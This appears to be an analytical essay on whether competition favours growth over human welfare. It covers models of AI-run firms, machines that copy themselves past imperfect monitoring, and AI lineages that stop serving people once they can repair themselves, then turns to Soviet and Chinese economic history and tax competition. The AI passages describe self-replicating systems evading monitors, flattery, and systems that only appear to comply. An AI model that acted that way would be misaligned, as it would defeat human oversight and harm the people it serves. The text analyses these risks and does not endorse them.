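The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued around 1950 that competition removes firms that don't make enough profit, whatever their managers intend. In the simplest version, firms grow only from the profits they keep. Suppose two firms each have 100 of capital that earns 10 a year. One keeps all 10 and grows at 10%. The other pays out 4 and grows at 6%, so its size relative to the first halves every 17 years.

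If the 4 goes to shareholders, they can reinvest it by buying new shares, so the firm need not fall behind. Money spent on workers or the public doesn't return to the firm this way. Suppose the second firm keeps spending 2 a year on a clinic, leaving 8 for its owners. Investors who can earn 10% elsewhere will value its 100 of capital at only 80, so they won't pay 100 for shares that finance another 100 of machines. A buyer could also take over the firm for a little over 80, close the clinic, and own capital worth 100. Even modest spending of this kind can therefore quickly lead to a takeover, unless the firm's owners refuse to sell.

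If the firm sells 50 of goods a year and its customers will pay 4% more because they approve of the clinic, the extra 2 covers the cost. Investors can also cover it by accepting a return of 8%, but they then take on the firm's disadvantage. Their wealth grows at 8% while other people's grows at 10%, so their share of the capital market halves every 35 years. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion about investors with mistaken expectations who finance firms that don't maximise profit: whether the firms survive depends on whether the investors do.

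Retaining profits doesn't necessarily serve owners either. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms face random losses. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more can last indefinitely, and after long enough almost all the survivors are firms that gave up dividends to stay solvent. Efficient firms don't always survive, because a firm's profits depend on prices, which change as its competitors grow and shrink. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) built a model in which inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

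### When machines do the buying

Customers who pay extra for decent treatment need money to spend. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, compares purchases to votes that could keep a fully automated economy working for people. In his model, only goods that people buy have a price of their own. An engine or a robot is worth only what it adds to those goods. At these prices, a process that wastes resources from the consumers' point of view cannot break even. Firms run by AI could then pursue profit and still serve people, although rich people would have more votes than poor people.

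This works because McAllester assumes that people are the only final buyers. An owner that reinvests everything is also a final buyer, and it wants more machines. If people make 60% of all purchases and will pay 5% extra for goods from responsible firms, the average premium across the market is 3%. If their share falls to 6%, the premium falls to 0.3%, and a firm that spends 2% of its sales on good works can no longer recover the cost unless it sells mainly to people. An AI system buying parts for an expanding robot factory has no reason to pay the premium, although one shopping for a pensioner can still follow her wishes.

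Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, consider a danger that comes from the machines themselves. In their model, machines make both consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine runs a copy of the software of the machine that built it. The software has one setting, *h*, which is the number of copies a machine makes of itself before it uses its remaining capacity for consumer goods. At *h* = 1, each machine replaces itself and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods for people. Firms divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines.

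Now suppose a copying error produces a few machines with a different *h*, too few to affect prices. The market equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no such mutants can outgrow the ordinary machines. Ely and Szentes find that the result depends on what buyers can see:

- If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of greedy machines can fall to zero. Firms then give them too little electricity to multiply, and an equilibrium that serves people well can be stable.
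- If buyers can see nothing, a machine with *h* = 1.01 gets the same electricity as the others and makes 1% more copies. The only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make nothing but machines. People still own the firms and the electricity, but both earn them nothing and they have nothing to consume.
- If buyers see a slightly inaccurate reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced, the only stable equilibrium is again the one with no consumption, however accurate the readings are.

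In the third result, which is the surprising one, readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, and buyers scrap all the copies whenever a reading is too high for an honest machine. If the likelihood of an error falls linearly to zero at that limit, a machine with *h* = 1.01 gets caught only 0.5% of the time. It makes 1% more copies, so its numbers still grow by about 0.5% a round and double in 140 rounds. If the largest possible error is ten times smaller, the most successful mutant has *h* = 1.0001 and takes about 14,000 rounds to double. Better monitoring therefore slows the mutants' growth greatly but never makes people safe in this model. Reaching zero consumption would take many further mutations, a process Ely and Szentes don't simulate.

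The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time, and it would die out. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the likelihood of an error fades smoothly to zero. They also leave out any regulator, and any way for the people who own the electricity to agree to withhold it. Even so, the model shows that legal ownership of everything may not be enough to protect people if their machines decide what gets made.

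### Firms that automate too much

Competition can also hurt people while they still work and do most of the buying. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each firm decides how many of its workers to replace with AI. A firm keeps all the wages it saves, but the workers it lays off spend less, and that loss is spread over all the firms in the industry. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss it causes. Every firm therefore replaces more workers than the firms would choose together, even if they all foresee exactly what will happen.

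In one of the paper's illustrations, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Calculating profits also requires a cost of integrating AI, which rises as firms automate harder tasks. The table assumes this cost would reach half the wage bill if a firm automated everything.

| | Tasks automated | Workers' income | Profit, compared with no automation |
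|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide together | 35% | −25% | +6.1% of the wage bill |
| Ten competing firms | 67% | −47% | +1.2% of the wage bill |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | −49% | No change |

Workers lose nearly half their income, and in the most competitive industry the owners gain nothing from that loss. The race to automate is negative-sum, so workers and owners both have a reason to want an agreement to limit it. A voluntary agreement wouldn't hold, because each firm earns more by automating further, whatever the others do.

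Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms reduce the excess automation but don't end it. Bargaining between firms fails for the reason just given. A tax on capital income takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable. A universal basic income makes layoffs less painful, but a firm still saves as much as before by replacing one more worker. Only a tax on each automated task, set equal to the damage the firm causes to others, ends the excess automation. With ten firms and the numbers above, the tax would be about 32% of a worker's wage, and the revenue could pay for retraining.

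The finding on capital taxes doesn't contradict Trammell and Patel, who want such taxes for a separate reason, to stop wealth from concentrating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite layoffs as evidence that the race has begun, including those at the payments company Block, which cut almost half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and credited AI. Those cuts show that firms are automating, but not that lost wages have hurt other firms' sales.

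The model also assumes that the industry depends on workers' spending and that automation does not change each firm's output. In an extension where AI raises output, the excess is worse. In a growth economy, firms can sell machines to each other, so a fall in wages need not reduce their revenue. If it does not, their owners would have no self-interested reason to support the tax.

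## AI systems that depend on human support

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because machines could not exist without them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems that spend resources on people can outgrow systems that spend nothing on them, because people help AI systems recover from disasters.

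The competitors in the model are lineages, groups of AI systems with the same design and behaviour, such as one company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed system puts all the resources it earns into its successors, while an aligned system first spends a share *c* on a service to people, such as public health. "Aligned" describes only what a system does, whatever its goals. Each lineage has a fixed share of aligned systems, and its successors inherit that share.

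Systems in a lineage also share software, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all. In a mild real example on 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco trapped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In the model, each generation has a probability *p* of a much worse failure, which destroys every system that people don't restore. People restore some systems, and may favour the ones that served them.

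### Why insurance can beat faster growth

A population's long-run size depends on the product of its growth factors in each generation, so a single factor of zero cancels all earlier growth. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) illustrates this with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny generations, which come 75% of the time, each valley nest produces three offspring and plateau nests produce none. In rainy generations, floods drown the valley nests and each plateau nest produces three.

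Any single animal has better odds in the valley. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, animals that always chose it multiplied from 10 to nearly 16 million in 13 generations. Then rain killed them all. Animals that chose the valley 75% of the time numbered only about 31,000 at that point, but reached 174 million by generation 25.

Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to AI. In one of their examples, failures occur in 5% of generations, and an aligned system spends 10% of its earnings on service. In a normal generation, it can therefore pay for 1.8 successors, while a self-directed system can pay for two. After a failure, people restore every aligned system and no others. The table shows four such lineages over 20 generations, including one generation with a failure.

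| Aligned share | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, failure | Final size, compared with the half-aligned lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1 | 72% |

The self-directed lineage has the most successors on average, but it is the only one that dies out. The fully aligned lineage loses nothing in the failure, but it gives up too many successors in the other 19 generations to get that protection.

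### How much service selection favours

If people help only after failures, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 100% if it gives more than that. Here *s* is targeting accuracy: people restore an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so 0.5 means that they help at random. The ratio *h* compares what a lineage can restore by itself with what people can restore.

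The term *p*/*c* is the value of service as insurance, which is higher when failures are common and service takes few resources. The rest of the formula subtracts the protection a lineage gets without serving anyone, either because people help self-directed systems by mistake or because the lineage repairs itself. In the example, *p*/*c* is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. If people judge correctly which systems to help only 90% of the time, and the lineage can restore a tenth as much as people can, the best aligned share falls to 26%.

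Two thresholds follow. Selection favours no service at all if people direct their help too inaccurately, or if lineages can recover too well alone.

| Service costs 10% of earnings | Failure in 5% of generations | Failure in 2% of generations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest aligned share that selection favours | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy people must exceed, if AI cannot repair itself | 74% | 86% |
| Self-repair that ends all service, as a share of human help, if people make no mistakes | 53% | 20% |

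In the 5% case, people can therefore misdirect about a quarter of their help before AI systems are no longer better off serving them. This leaves more room for error than Ely and Szentes's market model, in which tiny monitoring errors were enough to leave people with nothing.

At *s* = 0.5, selection never favours service, however much good it does. Healthier and richer people may be able to support more AI systems, but lineages that did nothing to help them benefit as much as those that did. Spending on people improves a competitor's position only if the people then support that competitor rather than its rivals. The same applies to firms and states, which is why an economy can depend heavily on people without any single firm having a reason to look after them.

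People could also reward aligned systems in normal times, with money, data or hardware. If service costs a system 10% of its earnings and people judge correctly 90% of the time whether a system is aligned, a reward worth 12.5% of its normal earnings makes full alignment the best strategy. The reward then covers the cost of service even if failures are rare, much as customers who pay extra can keep a responsible firm in business.

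### How the advantage erodes

A lineage can spend its resources on backups and repair robots instead of on people. With 95% accuracy and the same costs as before, each unit spent on serving people brings nine extra units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on self-repair yields more than that, selection switches completely to self-repair, and the aligned share drops from 45% to zero. The lineage still spends about 4.5% of its earnings on protection, but none of that goes to people.

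Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose a lineage can restore 5% as much per system as people can. If the AI population then grows elevenfold while people's total capacity to help stays the same, that figure rises to 55%, above the 53% limit in the table. Failures may shrink the population and make human help valuable again, so the loss of alignment is permanent only if AI can keep growing without people.

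A lineage of AI systems can keep expanding without human help even if it can rebuild only a tiny fraction of its systems after a failure. If it grows by 50% in each normal generation and fails once every 20 generations, it grows about 2,200-fold between failures, so it needs to rebuild just one system in 2,200 on its own. Lo and Zhao simulate one lineage that rebuilds half its systems and soon stops serving people permanently, and another that rebuilds 3 in 10,000 and keeps becoming dependent on people again.

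People can also fail to support the systems that serve them, because identifying those systems and directing help to them takes time and money, while the resulting service may benefit everyone. Lo and Zhao model people who direct their help and people who help at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who direct their help do worse and eventually disappear, and so does the service. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, directed help can survive, but only once enough people already give it. In the 5% case, even if people who direct their help never make mistakes, they must make up more than 49% of the population before selection favours any service.

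Plants face a similar problem with the bacteria in their roots, which supply nitrogen in exchange for carbon. Underwood and Poole (2026) found in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* that pea plants compare nodules, the swellings that house the bacteria, across the whole root system and cut supplies to the less productive bacteria. A single plant uses its own resources to make the comparison and keeps the nitrogen, so it has less of a free-rider problem than a human population. A government that collects taxes and inspects AI systems for everyone might come closer to the plant's position.

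Such arrangements can also decay. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) gave young clover bacteria from the soil of Michigan plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years. It grew 55% less than clover given bacteria from unfertilised plots, because its best partner was rarer and its roots more often held poor ones. One possible reason is that plants with plenty of nitrogen from fertiliser stop punishing bad partners, but Bedwell and colleagues leave the cause open. Other field evidence in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* shows little effect from changes in crop management. If the parallel holds, people who can easily get what they need elsewhere may stop checking which AI systems serve them.

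Targeting accuracy may be hard to achieve in any case. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the hopeful argument that AI is unlikely to want domination, because people select it for being useful and even submissive. But it also warns that this selection produces flattery, which can reinforce users' unrealistic beliefs. When people reward flattery as if it were service, targeting accuracy falls. Lo and Zhao also consider direct human control over which AI systems may multiply. They find that it can favour service for a time, but can also favour systems that only appear to comply.

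### Some service may still be too little

The aligned share that suits an AI lineage need not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people:

human growth = growth without AI + AI's influence × (aligned share × benefit − self-directed share × harm)

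If AI's influence can increase without limit, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share of AI activity exceeds harm/(benefit + harm). When the benefit is twice the harm, this threshold is one third. Selection can favour an aligned share of up to 50% when failures occur in 5% of generations, which is enough, but only up to 20% when they occur in 2%. In the second case, if AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls towards zero, even though AI systems still serve people up to a fifth of the time.

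Accuracy matters here too. In the 5% case without self-repair, selection favours some service once people are right more than 74% of the time, but they must be right 87% of the time for service to reach a third.

In this model, AI that cannot repair itself at all cannot drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI systems, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population does less harm, and people recover. In one simulation this cycle repeats, so people still suffer recurring declines.

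If AI can repair enough of itself, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulate a growing human population whose capacity to help rises with its numbers, alongside AI that can rebuild half its systems by itself. People win if they become numerous enough to make serving them worthwhile before AI becomes abundant enough to reverse their growth. In one run, five failures in the first human generation delayed AI's expansion, and people won. Another run with the same starting point had only one failure, and people headed for extinction. People won within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

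### How much depends on the assumptions

The extinction results depend heavily on the equation for human growth, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from an account of production or resources. They don't explain how self-directed AI harms people, though it might outbid them for land and energy. If people have secure rights to what they need, the harm could be small, and the human population could keep growing even with no aligned AI. Population is also a poor measure of welfare, since birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. The results on selection among AI lineages are more reliable because they don't need this equation.

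Lo and Zhao also test how often selection favours enough service for human survival, using 400,000 combinations of values drawn from wide ranges, including failures in 0.1% to 5% of generations, service costs of 2% to 50%, and required aligned shares of 10% to 90%. It does so in only 2.4% of the combinations. Changing any one of four ranges in people's favour (failures, costs, accuracy or the required share) raises this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raises it to 99.7%. Rewards in normal times help more than most single changes. If they are worth 20% of a system's earnings, the figure rises to 36.4%.

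Nobody knows which values are realistic, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. No failures as destructive as those in the model have been recorded, so their assumed frequency is close to a guess. The test also favours service by assuming that AI cannot repair itself. If AI can restore even a tenth as much as people can, selection favours providing no service in 95% of the combinations.

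Another assumption is that systems in a lineage act independently, so that some can serve people while others multiply, but copies of the same model may well act alike. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which uses the same evolutionary framework, gives the example of a lineage whose copies all put their task ahead of a rule of conduct. That lineage dies out the first time its environment rewards following the rule instead. If all copies must make the same choice, a lineage can no longer hedge, and selection favours either full service or none. In the 5% case with perfect accuracy, the level of self-repair at which service ends falls from 53% of human help to 16%. In the 2% case, this threshold falls from 20% to 0.6%.

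Selection can also be slow. In the 5% example, a half-aligned lineage that starts at a hundredth the size of a fully aligned one needs at least 275 generations on average to catch up, or about 70 years if a generation lasts three months. Companies and governments choose which systems to build much faster than that, and their choices could easily outweigh this kind of selection.

### From AI lineages to whole economies

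A welfare economy is more likely than an aligned lineage to benefit from what it spends on people. Lineages compete for help from the same people, who may reward the wrong ones, but citizens of a welfare economy have an obvious reason to rebuild their own economy before a rival's.

But the protection would have to be very valuable. Suppose a welfare economy consumes a tenth of its net output and grows at 27% a year, while its rival grows at 30%. If a major failure strikes both economies every 20 years, the welfare economy keeps up only if its people's help lets it keep at least 1.8 times the share of its capital that the rival keeps. If the welfare economy loses nothing, the rival must lose at least 45% of its capital each time. If the welfare economy consumes 58% of its net output instead, and still loses nothing, the rival must lose at least 97%.

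The growth economy can also reduce its risk more cheaply. Brennan and Lo show that when individuals face separate risks instead of a shared one, selection favours whatever does best on average. If a growth economy ran several unrelated AI designs on separate power networks, its risks would be more separate, so human help would give its rival less of an advantage.

Repairing a failed economy takes labour, so people who can do it keep a little of the bargaining power that full automation takes away, but only while they maintain skills that the economy no longer needs in normal years. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance formula to people's ability to manage without AI. If AI fails in 10% of human generations and staying independent reduces a person's number of offspring by 30%, selection favours independence only a third of the time, and less often as AI becomes more reliable.

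Only part of a welfare economy's spending would buy this protection. Training engineers and keeping them fit for work might help after a failure, but caring for the very old would not. A growth economy could support its own engineers for the same reason, without spending anything on the rest of its people.

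## The Soviet Union and China as growth-first economies

No state has yet run without human labour, but the Soviet Union and China both invested an unusually large share of their output and kept consumption unusually low. Soviet planners did this deliberately, to catch up with the United States. China's low consumption owes more to weak social insurance and anxious savers, though its growth has relied heavily on the investment those savings fund. Both states needed healthy, educated workers, so neither was a growth economy in the full sense.

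### What the Soviet Union gave up and what it got

Stalin's first Five-Year Plan began in 1928, when consumption made up 73% of Soviet output. By 1980 it made up 55%, even counting free schooling and health care. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, a 1988 survey of Western research, compares the Soviet economy with industrial market economies:

| Share of output | Soviet Union | Typical in the West |
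|---|---|---|
| Fixed investment | 27–29%, from about 1960 | About 20% |
| Defence | 15–17%, early 1980s | A third of that, or less |
| Consumption | 55%, 1980 | 65–71% |

Ofer puts the American defence burden at about a third of the Soviet one, while the CIA calculated that defence took 7% of American output and 14% of Soviet output in the early 1980s. In 1976 the average Soviet citizen consumed little more than a third as much as the average American, and spent far longer queuing.

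Soviet output grew by 5.7% a year in the 1950s, 4.2% a year from 1960 to 1980, and 2% a year in the early 1980s. It rose from a quarter of American output in 1928 to 40% in 1955, 50% in 1965 and about 60% in 1977. Those ratios imply that Soviet output grew faster than American output by 2.2 percentage points a year between 1955 and 1965 and 1.5 points a year between 1965 and 1977. The catching up then stopped, with Soviet output per person slipping from 52% of the American level in 1975 to 50% in 1980. The economic historian Angus Maddison's later estimates are lower for the post-war years, with total Soviet output at about 43% of American output in 1973 and 34% in 1990.

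The Soviet strategy looks less successful when compared with Western Europe. Between 1950 and 1980, output per person grew about as fast there as in the Soviet Union, and faster in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, although these countries consumed a much larger share of their output. The Soviet Union also had more of its people in the workforce. In 1980, 87% of working-age people there had jobs or were looking for them, against 67% in Western Europe and 71% in the United States. Output per worker grew by 2.9% a year in the Soviet Union and 3.9% in Western Europe, so spending more on people did not visibly slow Western Europe's growth.

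Solow's formula suggests why the sacrifice achieved so little. If capital's share of income is one third, an economy that invests 28% of its output ends up only 18% larger than an otherwise identical one that invests 20%.

The Soviet Union could still threaten the United States with a smaller economy. The CIA estimated that Soviet military programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, while the United States spent $204 billion. The Soviet Union had little more than half of America's output, but matched its military spending by devoting twice the share of output to it. A welfare economy that fell behind could do the same for a while, but if it were a fifth of its rival's size, it would have to spend 35% of its output on its military to match a rival that spent 7%.

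### The overtaking that never came

The Harvard Crimson (1960) reported in October of that year on a forecast by Abram Bergson, the leading Western authority on Soviet national income. He expected Soviet growth to continue at 7% a year and thought the Soviets would probably catch up in the 1980s if American growth stayed at 3.5%. The arithmetic was sound, since at those growth rates an economy half the size of its rival catches up in about 20 years.

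A generation of students read similar dates in Paul Samuelson's economics textbook. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half of America's and predicted that it would overtake America's as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By 1980 the dates had become 2002 and 2012. In fairness to Samuelson, if the gap in growth rates from 1955 to 1965 had lasted, the Soviet economy would have caught up in 1996, a year before the later of his original dates.

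Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found the same optimism in other textbooks. From 1960 to 1980, textbook writers said the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, but successive editions gave the same ratio between the sizes of the two economies. If the Soviet economy had been growing faster, that ratio would have changed. Levy and Peart attribute the error partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient, which let economists ignore how its institutions worked. Better information was available from the CIA, whose estimates of slowing Soviet growth did much to calm fears of being overtaken, according to *Watching the Bear*, the agency's retrospective on its Soviet analysis.

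### Did the sacrifice work in the 1930s?

The strongest case for the Soviet strategy comes from its first decade. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, Allen argues that planning raised investment and living standards together. He built a fifty-equation model of the economy and used it to simulate the years from 1928 to 1939 under different policies. One policy he varied was the share of producer goods, such as steel and machinery, used to make more producer goods. That share rose from 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s.

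| Simulated output in 1939, billions of 1937 roubles | 7% reinvested | 23% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hire only while it pays | 241 | 290 |
| Firms hire to meet output targets, peasants farm freely | 285 | 348 |
| The same, with collective farms | 270 | 365 |

Actual output was 201 in 1928 and 345 in 1939. Reinvestment raised the 1939 figure by 21% even with ordinary profit-seeking firms. The next gain came from output targets and "soft" budgets, which meant the state covered a firm's losses. Managers therefore hired workers whom a private employer would have turned away. Collectivising the farms added only 5% when the reinvestment rate was high, and reduced output when it was low.

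Allen estimates that Soviet consumption per person rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Ofer reports older estimates in which household consumption per person fell slightly while health care and schooling expanded fourfold. Allen accepts that real wages fell in most urban jobs. The gains went mainly to peasants who moved to the cities, where even poorly paid workers consumed more than villagers had. Russia had far more people on the land than its farms needed, and putting them to work in factories produced more machines and more consumer goods at the same time.

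*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) reaches a bleaker conclusion with a different method. It uses a standard growth model to estimate how distorted Soviet markets were, and compares the results with a projection of the tsarist economy. By its estimates, Stalin's policies made people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 was 1% worse off over a lifetime, not counting the harm from political repression.

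The two sides agree that the economy was transformed. Cheremukhin and colleagues put growth in output per person at 80% over the twelve years, while farming's share of the workforce fell from 74% to 54%. The two sides disagree about how Russia's economy would have developed otherwise. Allen thinks it would have stagnated like most poor countries of the time, since tsarist growth had depended on high wheat prices that later collapsed. That seems plausible, but his verdict then depends on a counterfactual nobody can observe. *New Russian Economic History*, by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, finds that Russia lagged well behind the advanced economies throughout its history, which counts against strong optimism about either regime.

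The output and welfare figures don't show how much people suffered. The famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people, and the secret police shot nearly 700,000 in 1937 and 1938. Allen calculates that there was almost as much food per person in 1932 as in 1929, when there was no famine, so people starved because of how the state distributed food. If his simulation is right, the policy behind the famine raised output by about 5%.

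### Why Soviet growth faded

An economy can draw on its idle farm workers only once. The Soviet capital stock doubled every eight or nine years until 1975, but workforce growth eventually slowed to 0.6% a year. Factories then lacked the workers to run all their machines. Vacancies on the first shift rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985, and an official at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported in the 1970s that at least a tenth of new capital stood unused for lack of labour.

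Easterly and Fischer (1995, *The Soviet Economic Decline*) found that, after adjusting for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. Heavy investment alone couldn't explain this, because capital had also grown faster than output in Japan and South Korea. They argued that the Soviet Union did worse because its capital was a poor substitute for labour.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their machinery per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery. Economists often estimate it at about 1 for advanced economies, while Martin Weitzman's 1970 study of Soviet data estimated it at 0.4. The difference matters a great deal when capital grows and the workforce doesn't. The table assumes that capital's share of income starts at one third.

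| Capital, with the same workforce | Output gain if σ = 1 | Output gain if σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 26% | 18% |
| Four times | 59% | 26% |
| Eight times | 100% | 29% |
| Without limit | Without limit | 31% |

At the lower value, the first doubling of capital brings most of the gain that any amount of machinery could ever bring.

The statistics behind this account are shaky. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare found an error in Easterly and Fischer's calculations that substantially changed their results, and they published a reply. The blog Nintil treats the correction as evidence against the low-substitution explanation. The unfilled vacancies still suggest that labour was short, though they don't show that better-run factories would have needed as many workers.

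Allen himself doubts that Soviet machines were unusually poor at replacing people, and blames bad investment decisions instead. From the 1960s, planners spent heavily on refitting old factories that they should have closed, and on Siberian oil and minerals as older fields ran down. Recorded capital grew quickly, but much of the spending was wasted. Central planning had worked when the task was to build steel mills, but it failed once planners chose badly. On his account, managers largely carried out the plans, so weak incentives, the usual explanation, were not the main problem.

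Ofer gives incentives more weight. When growth slowed, planners first cut the increase in consumer goods. Workers then had less to buy with their wages and less reason to work hard, which slowed growth further. So some of the consumption that planners had treated as a cost was maintaining production. Growth also slowed, he argues, because the amount of information central planners needed grew faster than the economy and because Western technology became harder to borrow.

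Military spending took engineers as well as money. Allen attributes half of the fall in growth per person to slower productivity growth, and argues that the arms race could explain at most that half. Easterly and Fischer found only some evidence of a modest effect. I think the slowdown came mainly from scarce labour and wasted investment, which made each other worse.

### China's savings and everyone else's factories

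Private consumption rose from 37.8% of Chinese output in 2022 to 40.1% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Investment was 38.8%, well above the Soviet share.

Chinese households save heavily because public pensions and health insurance are limited, and because many migrants to the cities lack the *hukou*, or household registration, that gives access to local services. The country as a whole saved 42.1% of its output in 2025. Output that a country does not consume must either be invested at home or become a current account surplus. China invested 38.8% at home and ran a surplus of 3.3%, most of which came from selling more goods abroad than it bought.

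Housing used to absorb much of the money, but investment in it has fallen since 2020 from 12.3% of output to 6.1%, and exports have partly replaced it. Net exports supplied 1.6 points of China's 5% growth in 2025. Weak spending at home has also kept China's inflation below that of its trading partners, making Chinese goods about 14% cheaper relative to theirs since 2021. Government support for favoured industries adds to the effect. The IMF values it at about 4% of output in 2023, against 1.5% for state aid in the European Union, though the two figures are hard to compare.

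Other countries' manufacturers therefore face cheaper competitors, and the IMF reports that Chinese firms have gained market share. Buyers of Chinese goods benefit from the lower prices. When Chinese export price inflation falls by 1 percentage point, core inflation in Asian trading partners is 0.1 points lower six months later. These findings don't measure lost factories or jobs, so the damage to rival industries remains uncertain. The IMF also worries that China's dominance in particular sectors makes other countries' supply chains fragile. China has already shown this risk by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

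Rivals have defended themselves with tariffs. By December 2025 the average American tariff on Chinese goods was about 23 percentage points higher than in 2024, and the European Union and Canada had imposed tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Chinese exporters sold more to South-East Asia and elsewhere instead. The IMF expects the higher tariffs to reduce China's output by only about 1% over the medium term.

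The costs inside China look larger. Firms making solar panels, batteries, electric cars and steel have built more capacity than they can use profitably, and they cut prices to keep it running. Officials call this "involution". Producer prices have fallen for more than three years, and the return on assets at private industrial firms dropped from 7.5% in 2018 to 4.5% in 2024. The IMF estimates that industrial policy lowers output by about 2% because it misdirects resources. The IMF also projects growth of 3.4% in 2030, as the workforce shrinks and investment earns less.

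At this point, spending more on people may not put China at a disadvantage. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026) recommends moving public money from investment and industrial subsidies to health care, pensions and unemployment benefits, which could raise productivity as well as demand. The full set of reforms would raise consumption by about 4% of output over five years, to around 44%, still far below the United States. The Chinese government also wants higher consumption, but expects change to be slow because culture and an ageing population contribute to saving.

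### What automation would change

Full automation would remove several of the limits on growth in these economies. A shortage of workers could no longer leave machines idle, and hungry or discouraged workers could no longer slow production. Giving up consumption for investment would also raise output far more than it does now. If capital's share of income were 95%, investing 28% of output instead of 20% would eventually make an economy about 600 times larger, compared with 18% larger today.

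Weak demand slows China's growth, but it would not necessarily slow a growth economy. Chinese factories have spare capacity because households and foreigners won't buy everything they can make. Firms in a growth economy could sell machines to each other and use their spare capacity to build more. If they still had to sell to people, overcapacity would hold them back as it does Chinese firms now.

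Better software might solve the planners' information problem, but it wouldn't guarantee good choices. An AI system that allocated a whole economy's investment could make the same mistake everywhere, much as Gosplan did, and subsidies could still keep wasteful firms in business. Competing AI-run firms would be less exposed to economy-wide mistakes, because no single decision would commit all of them. Depleted oil fields and mines would still raise costs.

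Military spending would slow an automated economy more than it slowed the Soviet one. A growth economy with a net return of 30% that put 15% of its net output into weapons would lose 4.5 points of annual growth, more than a welfare economy would lose by consuming a tenth of its net output. This helps the welfare economy only if it can defend itself for less. The welfare economy could also use trade barriers, but they work only against a rival that needs foreign customers or supplies. An economy that makes its own machines and buys most of them may need neither.

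## Corporate tax competition and the global minimum tax

A growth economy that needs nothing from abroad can still attract a welfare economy's investors by taxing them less. States have competed for investors this way for over forty years. Because the records are good, corporate tax is the best-measured example of a race to the bottom, in which governments undercut each other until all of them collect less than they want.

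Suppose two equal countries share 200 units of capital, and its owners invest wherever they keep the most after tax. When the capital is split evenly, it earns 10% a year before tax. Capital's share of income is 90%, as it might be in a heavily automated economy, so the return falls only slightly as a country gains capital.

| Tax rates | Capital in A | Capital in B | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
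| Both 30% | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A 25%, B 30% | 133 | 67 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Both 25% | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both 18% | 100 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

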